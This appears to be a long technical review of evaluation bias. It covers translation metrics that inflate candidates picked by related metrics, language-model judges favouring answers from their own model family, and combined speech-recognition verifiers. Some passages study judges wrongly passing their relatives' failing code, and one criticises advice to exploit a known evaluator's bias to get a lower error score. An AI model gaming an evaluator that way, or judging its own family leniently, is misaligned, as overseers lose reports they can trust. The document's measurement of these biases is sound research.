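The usual precaution is to pick translations with one metric and score them with another. Pombal and colleagues tested this sentence by sentence. They first compared greedy translations from the 70-billion-parameter Tower model with those from the 7-billion one, where the improvement came from the larger model and not from picking. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. When they compared translations picked with COMET against greedy decoding, the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, but in roughly 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

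When BLEURT was used to pick the translations, COMET's scores shifted in the same direction, though by less. This shift is hard to see in the averages in the first table. BLEURT's picks scored 4.32 points lower than greedy decoding on chrF but only 0.16 lower on COMET, a much smaller drop than the usual relation between the two metrics would suggest. COMET's scores were therefore too high relative to chrF, even though COMET was not used for picking. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores, so chrF's higher scores for matching the reference's wording cannot fully explain it.

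They attribute the spread to correlation between metrics, which are trained on similar data and have similar designs. COMET and BLEURT correlate strongly, at 0.75 on the English-to-Chinese test set. But correlation alone is a poor guide to which metrics are safe. COMET correlates more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), yet selecting translations with COMET lowered chrF and raised CometKiwi. The spread depends on whether two metrics make the same mistakes, which an overall correlation does not show.

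One of Kovacs and colleagues' examples shows such a mistake. In a Chinese review, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers "not yet" and promises to send it in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL, which come from different families, both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. They scored it above the correct greedy translation, although the human rater marked it as a serious error. CometKiwi and COMET-22, which are related to xCOMET, scored it below the greedy translation.

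### When people rated the picks

For six of their language pairs, Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark the errors in translations of 400 passages per pair. Picking translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, but picking with several metrics at once did. In four cases, including MetricX's picks for Chinese to English, the raters' marks showed the picks to be significantly worse than greedy decoding, even though other neural metrics had scored them significantly better.

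Raters usually found fewer style problems in the chosen translations but more errors in meaning. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older systems gained from MBR mainly because it made their clumsy output more fluent. A modern language model already writes fluently, so MBR has less to improve, and the metric's bias can outweigh the benefit. Only one person rated each translation, but the same person rated all versions of a passage, so differences in strictness between raters could not favor one method.

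Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable result with plain best-of-N in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They generated up to 1,024 candidates with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model and used CometKiwi-22 to choose among them. Four bilingual raters then scored 50 English-to-Japanese passages per model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Human score, one candidate | Human score, best of 1,024 | Gain |
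|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The gains are real and mostly shrink as the model improves, which fits Kovacs and colleagues' explanation. These ratings also suggest that lower word overlap doesn't always mean lower quality. The raters preferred small models with 1,024 candidates to larger models with a single candidate, even though the larger models scored higher on BLEU and a variant of chrF.

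For English to Icelandic, the overlap metrics were probably right. As the number of candidates grew, the neural metrics kept rising while BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues looked at the output and found translations that mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, which neither CometKiwi nor the neural evaluators had penalized enough. Nobody rated the Icelandic translations, but Icelandic readers would see these words as errors.

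### First place at WMT24

In 2024, Unbabel entered its larger Tower model in the yearly comparison of translation systems run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The system generated 100 candidates per passage and picked one by MBR with COMET-22 (Rei, Pombal and colleagues, 2024, *TOWER-V2*). A second method, which combined several metrics including CometKiwi-XL, could replace that pick if all its quality metrics agreed.

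The WMT24 organizers published an automatic ranking before the human ratings were ready (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*). To limit the bias, they chose two metrics with different underlying models, MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-XL. Tower came first on all 11 language pairs under both metrics. According to Pombal and colleagues, it did not come first on all of them in the human ranking.

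Kocmi and colleagues had warned that systems using MBR would get "artificially higher scores". Their two metrics did not include COMET-22, but one of them, CometKiwi-XL, is related to it and appears to be the metric used in Tower's second step. MetricX is a better check because Rei and colleagues did not use any metric from that family to develop Tower. It also ranked Tower first everywhere, which could reflect real quality, mistakes that MetricX shares with COMET, or both.

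At least part of Tower's gain was real. In a test by Unbabel's own linguists, translations chosen with COMET scored 88.5 in German, compared with 85.4 for greedy decoding, and 85.5 in Chinese, compared with 84.1. The linguists rated only 100 samples in the first round.

The disagreement with human raters also varied greatly by language. Among the strongest systems, COMET's ranking of Tower agreed almost perfectly with the human one for English to Czech (0.996 on a 0 to 1 scale) but very poorly for Japanese to Chinese (0.218). A MetricX model had placed Tower's greedy translations behind those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its picked translations well ahead, both from Japanese and from English to Hindi. Inflation from picking would produce such a jump, but for Hindi the human ranking agreed with COMET's at 0.924. The WMT24 result shows that metrics can rank such a system too high, but without human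 ratings of Tower's greedy translations from the same contest, nobody can say how much of the error came from picking.

A year later, the organizers warned again in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic ranking might favor systems that pick among candidate translations.

### Correcting the score afterwards

Human ratings are expensive, so Pombal and colleagues tried to repair the biased metric with a method called MINTADJUST. Applied to COMET and Tower, it works as follows:

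1. Collect translations that no metric helped to pick, such as Tower's greedy output.
2. Score each of them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score of a translation from its other four scores. This model learns how COMET normally relates to the others. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many small decision trees.
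4. Score the picked translations with the four other metrics, and let the regression model predict what COMET would normally give them.
5. Rank the systems by the predicted COMET scores instead of the real ones.

If COMET gives a selected translation a score of 95, but usually gives about 88 to translations with similar scores on the other metrics, the corrected score will be near 88.

The test of the correction used soft pairwise accuracy on the 11 language pairs of WMT24. For two systems, let p_h be the p-value for the hypothesis that people prefer the first, and p_m the p-value for the hypothesis that the metric prefers it. Their agreement is 1 − |p_h − p_m|, which is near 1 if people and the metric are equally sure of the same winner, and near 0 if they are sure of opposite winners. The final score is the average agreement over the pairs of systems that included Tower.

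| Score used for ranking | All pairs with Tower | Tower against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| Average of the four other metrics | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction raises agreement by 0.0001 over all pairs and by 0.0071 among the strong systems, and Pombal and colleagues give no margin of error for either. About 60% of the second gain comes from Japanese to Chinese. The first column shows almost no change because larger changes cancel out. For example, agreement rose from 0.548 to 0.602 for English to Japanese but fell from 0.814 to 0.715 for English to Ukrainian.

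A better version reached 0.8656 over all pairs. It used only metrics that compare a translation with a reference, and it learned from the output of all the other systems. But that was the best of 18 versions on the same test data, so the gain would probably be smaller in a new contest.

The comparison with MetricX casts more doubt on the usual advice to score translations with a different metric from the one that picked them. MetricX scores agreed with people slightly less well than scores from COMET, which had picked the translations. MINTADJUST also depends on metrics other than COMET, and Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that interference distorts those too. If they all overrate the same fluent mistranslation, the COMET score that MINTADJUST predicts will also be too high.

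### Translation metrics and speech recognizers

The translation results make Yu and Kang's reversal more believable, because the same pattern appears with far larger gaps and many more metrics. They also suggest that the bias matters most when the system is already strong. Selection helped Qwen's weak models a great deal and the strong ones less, and F5-TTS, with a word error rate of about 2%, is more like the strong ones. The shared-error model also predicts that shared mistakes will make up more of the measured gain when the candidates differ little in true quality.

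The size of the effect in translation cannot be used to estimate its size in speech. Points of COMET cannot be converted into word errors, and candidate translations use different words, so they vary much more than ten readings of one sentence. An MBR verifier can also favor a mistake in translation because most candidates contain it, whereas a common mispronunciation has no such advantage in speech, where the target text is known.

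MINTADJUST would also be hard to transfer to the speech experiment. It needs several metrics with finely graded scores, but most sentences in the experiment have a WER of exactly zero. Yu and Kang could correct Whisper's scores only with the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT evaluators, which are closely related to each other, so the corrected score would be little more than a blend of those two.

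## Do language models favour answers from their own family?

A language model that judges other models' text either scores one answer at a time or picks the better of two. If it favours answers from its own family, it may be biased, or those answers may be better. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations in several ways, and their results differ between model families and tasks.

### Comparing judges instead of answers

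*Who Judges Matters* (September 2026) used four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Three of these have newer versions (Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3). Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers. The judges saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, because many judges favor whichever answer they read first. This produced 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge scored its own answers, so any favoritism toward its family benefited a different model.

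An answer gets 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A family's support from a judge is the average score of its answers. Each comparison has one point to divide, so each judge's support for the four families averages 0.5.

One test for bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families 0.460 on average, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this within-judge measure, the Qwen judge strongly favours its own family and the Yi judge does not.

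However, Qwen also had the best answers according to the judges as a group, and Yi had the worst. Across the four families, the within-judge measure has a correlation of 0.95 with ability, estimated from all wins and losses, so it mostly measures the quality of the answers.

The across-judge measure keeps the answers the same and compares the judges. The other three judges gave Qwen 0.544 on average, and Qwen's own judge gave it 0.076 more. Yi averaged only 0.421 from the three judges outside its family, but its own judge also gave it 0.076 more, so by this measure the two judges favored their families equally.

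| Family | Support from its own judge | Within-judge difference | Average support from the other judges | Across-judge difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

A little algebra explains the difference between the two measures. The support that judge j gives family c has three parts:

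P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here b(c) is how far the family's answers do better or worse than average with all the judges, and g(j, c) is the extra support from this particular judge. Both are deviations from an average, so they sum to zero over the four families. Qwen's b is 0.063, which means that the other three families must average −0.021. The gap is 0.084, or 4/3 of Qwen's b, and g grows by the same factor. For a family f and its own judge:

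Within-judge difference = 4/3 · (b(f) + g(f, f))

Across-judge difference = 4/3 · g(f, f)

Quality adds 0.084 to a true lift of 0.076 for Qwen, but subtracts 0.080 from the same lift for Yi, which hides it. The difference of differences for the speech verifiers used the same idea, but the family effect there depended on a few words.

A judge from the same family adds an average of 6.7 percentage points of support across the four families (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Support rises for every family, although Llama's interval runs from 0.7 to 6.0 points. The size of the increase depends a good deal on the set-up, falling to 4.6 points with smaller judges and to 3.7 when the Qwen judge is left out.

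### What the lift can include

The across-judge measure removes differences in quality that are reflected in all judges' scores, but not those reflected in only one judge's scores. If Qwen models write unusually careful explanations and only the Qwen judge gives them higher scores for it, the measure counts the difference as favoritism.

*Who Judges Matters* compared the judges with people to check whether the judges favoured their own family's answers because those answers were better. Two researchers chose the better answer in 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. The paper then added their verdicts, as a measure of quality, to a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the odds of a win. The coefficient for belonging to the judge's family barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382. This makes better answers a less likely explanation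 for the preference, but the researchers' disagreements make their verdicts a noisy measure of quality.

The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Random indecision cannot explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. The Gemma judge behaves more like one that picks the first answer about 88% of the time, whatever the answers contain.

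When a judge's choice changes after the answers are swapped, both answers get half a point, so the pair adds nothing to the measured lift. Order effects can therefore hide real favoritism. In the pairs where the judges' choices stayed the same, the lift was 21.1 points. That isn't a better estimate of the bias, because it includes only pairs on which the judges had a clear preference, and more of them come from the Qwen judge, which was more consistent.

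The make-up of a panel also affects which candidate wins. Replacing a balanced panel of all four families with one that had a single judge from a candidate's family changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Not all of these changes are favoritism, since a different panel also has different random errors and order effects. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of outcomes, probably mostly because Gemma tends to pick the first answer.

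Some evaluations use judges from the same model families as the candidates. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained small Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to comment on stories. Larger models from the same three families then chose the better comments by majority vote, so the judges of every trained model included one from its own family. Human readers also preferred the trained models' comments, so the result doesn't depend on those judges alone.

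### Do judges prefer text they find predictable?

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text, or token, given what came before. It usually assigns higher probabilities to text from a related model, and it may rate that text higher because it is more predictable, even if it is no better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the others. Tokens in the same-family answers were therefore about twice as predictable for the judge, with a typical probability of about 50% compared with 25%.

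Adding predictability to the study's regression reduced the coefficient for family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. An answer from the judge's family had a 35% advantage in odds over an otherwise similar answer before this adjustment, and a 12% advantage after it.

Predictability may not cause 61% of the bias, because shared training could both make a relative's text easier to predict and give the two models the same idea of a good answer. In that case, making the text less predictable would not remove the preference. Adding a predictor to a logistic regression can also change the other coefficients, even if it is unrelated to the other predictors. In addition, the measure of predictability covers only the first 400 characters of each answer. To test whether predictability causes the bias, researchers would need to rewrite answers to make them more or less predictable without changing their quality.

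Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that predictability fully explains the bias. Among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, judges still wrongly passed their own failures on coding problems 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models. On medical questions, the ratio was only 1.03. These figures concern a judge's own answers, so the result for other models in its family could differ.

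Whether a judge recognized its own writing made a clearer difference. On the coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

### Using human scores to adjust for quality

*Play Favorites* used human scores to adjust for answer quality. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The same models then served as judges: Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. The answers and judgments date from November 2024, and newer models have since superseded all the Claude, GPT and Llama versions.

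Its statistical model predicts a judge's score as follows:

Judge's score = a + d + β · (human score) + γ · (own answer) + λ · (relative's answer) + h + error

The constant a is a common baseline, and d is the judge's general leniency. The slope β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and h adjusts for the quality being scored, such as completeness. "Own answer" and "relative's answer" are each 1 if true and 0 if not. The family bias, λ, is how much higher the judge scores a relative's answer than an unrelated model's answer with the same human score.

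The GPT and Claude judges showed a positive family bias, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both older Claude models, so its bias was not limited to one strong model in the family. The biases are small in absolute terms, but most scores lie between 0.90 and the maximum of 1. A shift of 0.02, about the size of a judge's bias toward its own answers, could therefore change a ranking.

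Errors in the human scores could distort these estimates. If raters miss some of what makes an answer good, a judge that rightly rewards it can look biased. The three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most answers got high scores, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. A measure that corrects for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement.

GPT and Claude still showed substantial family bias when the study replaced the human scores with the average scores of judges from other families. This makes errors by the human raters a less likely explanation, although the replacement judges may share mistakes of their own.

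The results for Llama differ from those of *Who Judges Matters*, which found a small positive lift. That study used the newer Llama 3.1 and had its judges choose between two answers, so the difference could come from the models or the task.

### Can clear rules remove the bias?

A rubric replaces an overall score with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer avoids commas, which leaves less room for taste. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges from five families: three Gemma 3 models, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, three Qwen 3 models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Llama 4 models.

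The judges assessed answers from all 12 models on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. LiveCodeBench has coding problems, and the judges predicted whether each program would pass its tests. HealthBench has medical conversations and more subjective criteria. A program can't check them, so the reference was a majority vote by five of the judges, one from each family.

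The researchers counted how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed. The family ratio is the rate of these mistakes for other models in the judge's family, divided by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means the judge makes this mistake more often for its relatives. The table gives the range within each family.

| Family of the judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
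|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.03–1.04 | 0.94–1.27 | 1.02–1.22 |
| Llama | 1.06–1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Qwen | 1.04–1.18 | 1.15–1.41 | 1.00–1.06 |
| GPT | 1.16–1.50 | 8.95–11.91 | 1.10–1.37 |
| Claude | 1.07–1.10 | 1.62–1.70 | 0.89–0.91 |

On LiveCodeBench, 11 of the 12 judges overlooked a larger share of failures by models from their own family than by other models, even though tests determine whether an answer is correct. On IFEval the ratios are mostly close to 1, and on HealthBench the Llama and Claude judges were harsher on models from their own family than on others.

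The GPT ratios exaggerate the effect. GPT-5 predicted 97% of all test results correctly, so it rarely passed failing code from any source, and a few extra mistakes can multiply such a low rate.

These ratios also compare different candidates under the same judge, so they can be affected by the quality of the candidates. Even among programs known to have failed tests, some failures are harder to spot than others. A weak model may write code that obviously doesn't work, while a strong one may miss a single unusual case. The judge gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 8.95 for GPT-5's code and 5.97 for its own. If belonging to the same family fully explained the ratios, the judge's own code should have had at least as large an advantage.

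Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the programs by how many mistakes all 12 judges made on them. In the hardest group, the ratio for gpt-oss-120B's own code fell to 1.13, close to no bias, but the ratio for GPT-5's own code remained at 13.74. Difficulty may therefore explain much of gpt-oss-120B's apparent bias but much less of GPT-5's.

### Comparing the rubric judges with one another

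The published HealthBench scores also allow the across-judge comparison, although Pombal and colleagues did not make it. They report how much each judge's score for each model differs from the reference, after adjusting for the judge's general leniency. On a 100-point scale, gpt-oss-120B scored GPT-5 1.96 points below the reference, while the ten judges from other families scored it 4.80 points below on average, a difference of 2.84 points. GPT-5 scored gpt-oss-120B 0.52 points higher than the judges from other families did. The average difference for the GPT family is 1.7 points.

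| Family | Extra points from related judges |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.4 |
| GPT | 1.7 |
| Claude | 0.4 |
| Qwen | −0.2 |
| Llama | −1.6 |

This leaves out every model's score for itself. The Claude judges no longer appear to penalize their relatives, but the Llama judges still do. The Gemma figure depends mainly on the smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, which greatly overrated its larger relatives. Without it as a judge, the figure falls to 0.5.

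The numbers have no error bars, and the calculation doesn't correct for weak judges' tendency to underrate strong models such as GPT-5. Still, the result is much less uniform than in *Who Judges Matters*, where all four families gained. The type of judgment may explain part of the difference. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favored their own answers far more when choosing between two answers than when applying a rubric, and *Who Judges Matters* used only pairwise choices.

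### Shared parts and shared training data

Model families with different names can also share components. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write captions for 4,500 photographs. Each model scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 4B, DeepSeek-VL2, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-3.5-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5, Eagle2 and Molmo. Newer models have superseded GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and LLaVA-1.5 is older than the other two LLaVA models.

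To separate bias from quality, Koyama and colleagues standardized the average scores in two steps:

1. For each judge, they subtracted the mean of its 12 scores and divided by their standard deviation. This removes differences in leniency and in how widely judges spread their scores.
2. They did the same for each caption writer, across the 12 judges. This removes the writer's general quality, much as the across-judge comparison does.

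A score above zero means that a judge rates a writer higher than the average judge does. All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions. Koyama and colleagues also report that models within some families favored one another, and that LLaVA-1.5 favored captions from other LLaVA models. They suggest that these models reuse the connector, which passes information from the image to the language model, and were trained on overlapping sets of instructions.

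InternVL2.5 had the highest score for its own captions, at 3.02. With 12 judges, no score can exceed about 3.3, so it stands out clearly from the rest. But the score doesn't measure the size of the bias. If 11 judges rate a caption writer at exactly 0.70, the twelfth gets the maximum score whether it gives 0.71 or 0.90. The method can show which judge is unusual, but not whether the difference would matter in a ranking.

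A judge can also be connected to the model it evaluates through training data, because developers often train new models on text written by existing ones. If the existing model then judges the new one, it may recognize its own style and give it higher scores. Li, Sun and colleagues call this preference leakage in their paper of that name, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Pombal and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that judges can favor models trained on data the judges generated.

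The across-judge measure treats judges with different names as unrelated. If Yi had learned from Qwen's answers and the Qwen judge favored it for that reason, the average support from Yi's "unrelated" judges would rise, and the measured lift from Yi's own judge would shrink. A small measured family effect could therefore mean either that judges are fair or that several families share the same bias. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree through training data, and that nobody has settled how to measure this relatedness.

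### A study that found no consistent advantage

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues looked for family bias as a side check. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-30B each explained how 84 small neural networks worked. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the explanations. OpenAI and Google have since announced newer models.

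The judges decided whether each explanation correctly identified the network's task. They also scored the descriptions of its individual parts.

| What the judge scored | Judge | Score for GPT-5.4 | Score for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Parts | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Parts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that neither judge consistently favored its own family. Gemini gave GPT-5.4's descriptions of the parts higher scores than GPT-5.4 did, and both judges ranked the four models in the same order on the task.

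On the task scores alone, however, each judge favored itself. Gemini led GPT-5.4 by 12 points under the GPT-5.4 judge and by 23 under the Gemini judge. As in the speech comparison, the 11-point difference is the sum of the advantages the two judges gave themselves, an average of 5.5 points each. For the parts, the same calculation gives −3 points, meaning no advantage.

An advantage of 5 or 6 points corresponds to four or five of the 84 networks, and Khan and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores. Their check therefore doesn't rule out a bias as large as the one in *Who Judges Matters*. It also compares each judge with itself, and the only other families, Claude and Qwen, had no judge. The unchanged ranking is more reassuring for their study, because the gaps between the models were too large for a bias of a few points to close.

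### When the answers are known to be right or wrong

When the generator and the verifier come from the same family, family bias can lead the system to return a wrong answer. Researchers can measure this harm on problems with known answers without deciding whose preferences are right.

Lu and colleagues (2025) measure a verifier's usefulness by its verifier gain:

Verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

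Solver accuracy is the share of all solutions that are correct. Precision is the share of solutions accepted by the verifier that are correct. The verifier's gain is precision minus solver accuracy, so if 60% of a solver's solutions are correct and 80% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 20 points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, and so does one that accepts solutions at random.

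The gain depends on two kinds of mistake. Let p be the solver's accuracy, t the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then:

Precision = p · t / (p · t + (1 − p) · f)

Flaws that the verifier shares with the generator would mainly increase f, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Suppose that p is 60%, t is 90%, and f is 20% for an unrelated verifier and 34% for a related one. The related verifier then accepts 1.7 times as many wrong solutions, which matches the larger of the two ratios for Claude on LiveCodeBench.

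| Verifier | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 20% | 87.1% | 27.1 points |
| Related | 34% | 79.9% | 19.9 points |

The related verifier still helps, but it provides about a quarter less benefit than an unrelated one. Lu and colleagues also found a larger gain when the verifier and solver came from different families.

The gain corresponds to a procedure that generates solutions until the verifier accepts one. For a single problem, the chance that the accepted solution is correct equals the precision, as long as the verifier eventually accepts something. Over a set of problems, precision is only an estimate of the final accuracy, because easy problems produce more accepted solutions and so count for more in the precision, while the procedure delivers one solution for each problem.

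Solver accuracy also limits the gain. If the solver in the example were right 90% of the time, the unrelated verifier would gain 7.6 points and the related one 6.0, even though their error rates would not change. A family with unusually strong solvers would therefore show small gains with any verifier, related or not. In a fair comparison, related and unrelated verifiers check the same solver's answers, just as every judge evaluates the same family's answers in the across-judge measure.

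## Does combining verifiers from different families help?

A Distil-Whisper verifier and a wav2vec 2.0 verifier probably make different mistakes, so using both to choose which recording the system keeps should reduce the effect of errors peculiar to either one. Yu and Kang tested this on their F5-TTS recordings. With three candidates it didn't help, but with five or ten the combined verifiers matched or slightly beat the better single verifier on average.

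### Two ways to combine rankings

Both of their rules use w2v2-base and distil-v3. Each verifier ranks the candidates by the sum of WER and CER, with rank 1 for the best. The average-rank rule keeps the candidate whose two ranks have the lowest average. The worst-rank rule takes the worse of each candidate's two ranks and keeps the candidate for which that number is lowest.

| Candidate | Rank from verifier 1 | Rank from verifier 2 | Average rank | Worst rank |
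|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Candidates 2 and 3 tie under the average-rank rule, but candidate 2 wins under the worst-rank rule. Candidate 1 loses under both because the second verifier ranks it last, even though the first ranks it highest.

With three candidates and no ties in either ranking, the two rules differ only when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. All three candidates then have the same average rank, but the worst-rank rule picks the middle one. With five, the rules can favor different candidates. For example, a candidate ranked first by one verifier and fourth by the other beats one ranked third by both on average rank (2.5 against 3) but loses on worst rank (4 against 3).

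Ranks also limit the damage from a single terrible transcript. A WER of 500% from one verifier would outweigh the other verifier's score in an average of error rates, but in a ranking it only puts the candidate last. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) describes the same danger in panels of language-model judges, where one corrupted judge can bias the standard way of pooling scores by any amount.

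Ties between perfect transcripts are a bigger problem for ranks, and Yu and Kang do not explain how they handled them. If candidates tied under one verifier share a rank, the other verifier's ranking determines the choice between them. If the program instead ranks tied candidates in the order they were generated, those ranks arbitrarily favor earlier candidates, which can outweigh a real difference in the other verifier's ranking.

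### Results with three, five and ten candidates

The p-values in the table compare each combination with unselected speech under the Whisper evaluator.

| Rule | Candidates | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Mean WER | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 3 | 2.01 | 1.43 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| Average rank | 5 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 0.001 |
| Average rank | 10 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.61 | below 0.001 |
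| Worst rank | 3 | 1.99 | 1.42 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 0.12 |
| Worst rank | 5 | 1.80 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.63 | below 0.001 |
| Worst rank | 10 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.62 | 1.61 | below 0.001 |

With three candidates, neither combination rule is significantly better than unselected speech when Whisper is the evaluator. The average-rank rule, at 2.01%, is slightly worse than either of its members alone (1.99% for w2v2-base and 1.88% for distil-v3).

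With five candidates, the average-rank rule significantly improves on unselected speech under all three evaluators (p = 0.001 for Whisper, 0.022 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.0002 for HuBERT). Yu and Kang report that no other setting does so, but the distinction is narrow. The worst-rank rule with ten candidates has the same WER under wav2vec 2.0 and a lower WER under the other two evaluators, yet it must have missed significance under at least one of the three. As with the single verifiers, the tests compare only with unselected speech, so they don't show that selecting with two verifiers works better than selecting with one.

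The combinations also avoid the jump in w2v2-base's WER under Whisper at five candidates. If one or two very bad transcripts caused that jump, distil-v3 probably ranked the same recordings low, which kept the combinations from selecting them. This would help listeners only if the problem was in the speech itself rather than in Whisper's transcription of it.

### The tie with ten candidates

With ten candidates, both combinations have a mean WER of 1.61%, the same as distil-v3 alone. That mean may understate what the second verifier adds, because it includes the score from Whisper large-v3, the model from which distil-v3 was distilled.

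| Verifier, ten candidates | Mean of three evaluators | Mean without Whisper | HuBERT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2v2-base | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.72 |
| distil-v3 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Average rank | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| Worst rank | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.62 |

Without Whisper, the combinations lead both single verifiers by about 0.05 points. The HuBERT column is the fairest of the three because HuBERT is the only evaluator outside both verifiers' named families. The combinations lead distil-v3 by 0.06 to 0.08 points and w2v2-base by 0.10 to 0.12 in that column.

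HuBERT is not fully independent either. It was probably trained on the same LibriSpeech transcripts as the wav2vec 2.0 models, so its scores might be biased toward the w2v2-base half of the combination. But w2v2-base alone ranks last when HuBERT is the evaluator, so this bias probably doesn't explain the combination's whole lead.

Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the lead. The 0.26-point gain under HuBERT has a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 0.07 points. If the noise is similar when comparing two verifiers, a lead of 0.08 points is roughly one standard error. The lead was about as large with five candidates, but those five are among the ten, so the two results are only partly independent.

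Yu and Kang recommend using distil-v3 with ten candidates if the evaluator is known to be from its family, and otherwise combining the two verifiers and using five candidates. The first half of that advice helps get a low score, but it does so by exploiting the bias that the study set out to expose, so it is poor advice for anyone who wants clearer speech.

### Adding a second Whisper relative

Before testing the pair, Yu and Kang had tried average rank with all three of their verifiers. Two of the three, distil-sm and distil-v3, are Distil-Whisper models, so the Whisper family had two thirds of the vote. These are the results with three candidates:

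| Verifier | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| distil-v3 alone | 1.88 | 1.45 | 1.74 |
| w2v2-base and distil-v3 | 2.01 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| All three | 1.91 | 1.45 | 1.76 |

Adding distil-sm to the pair lowers WER by 0.10 points under Whisper and raises it by 0.02 under each of the other evaluators. This is the expected effect of giving the Whisper family more weight, but 0.10 points is little more than one standard error and 0.02 is far less. A third verifier also breaks many of the ties left by a pair. The three verifiers together never beat distil-v3 alone.

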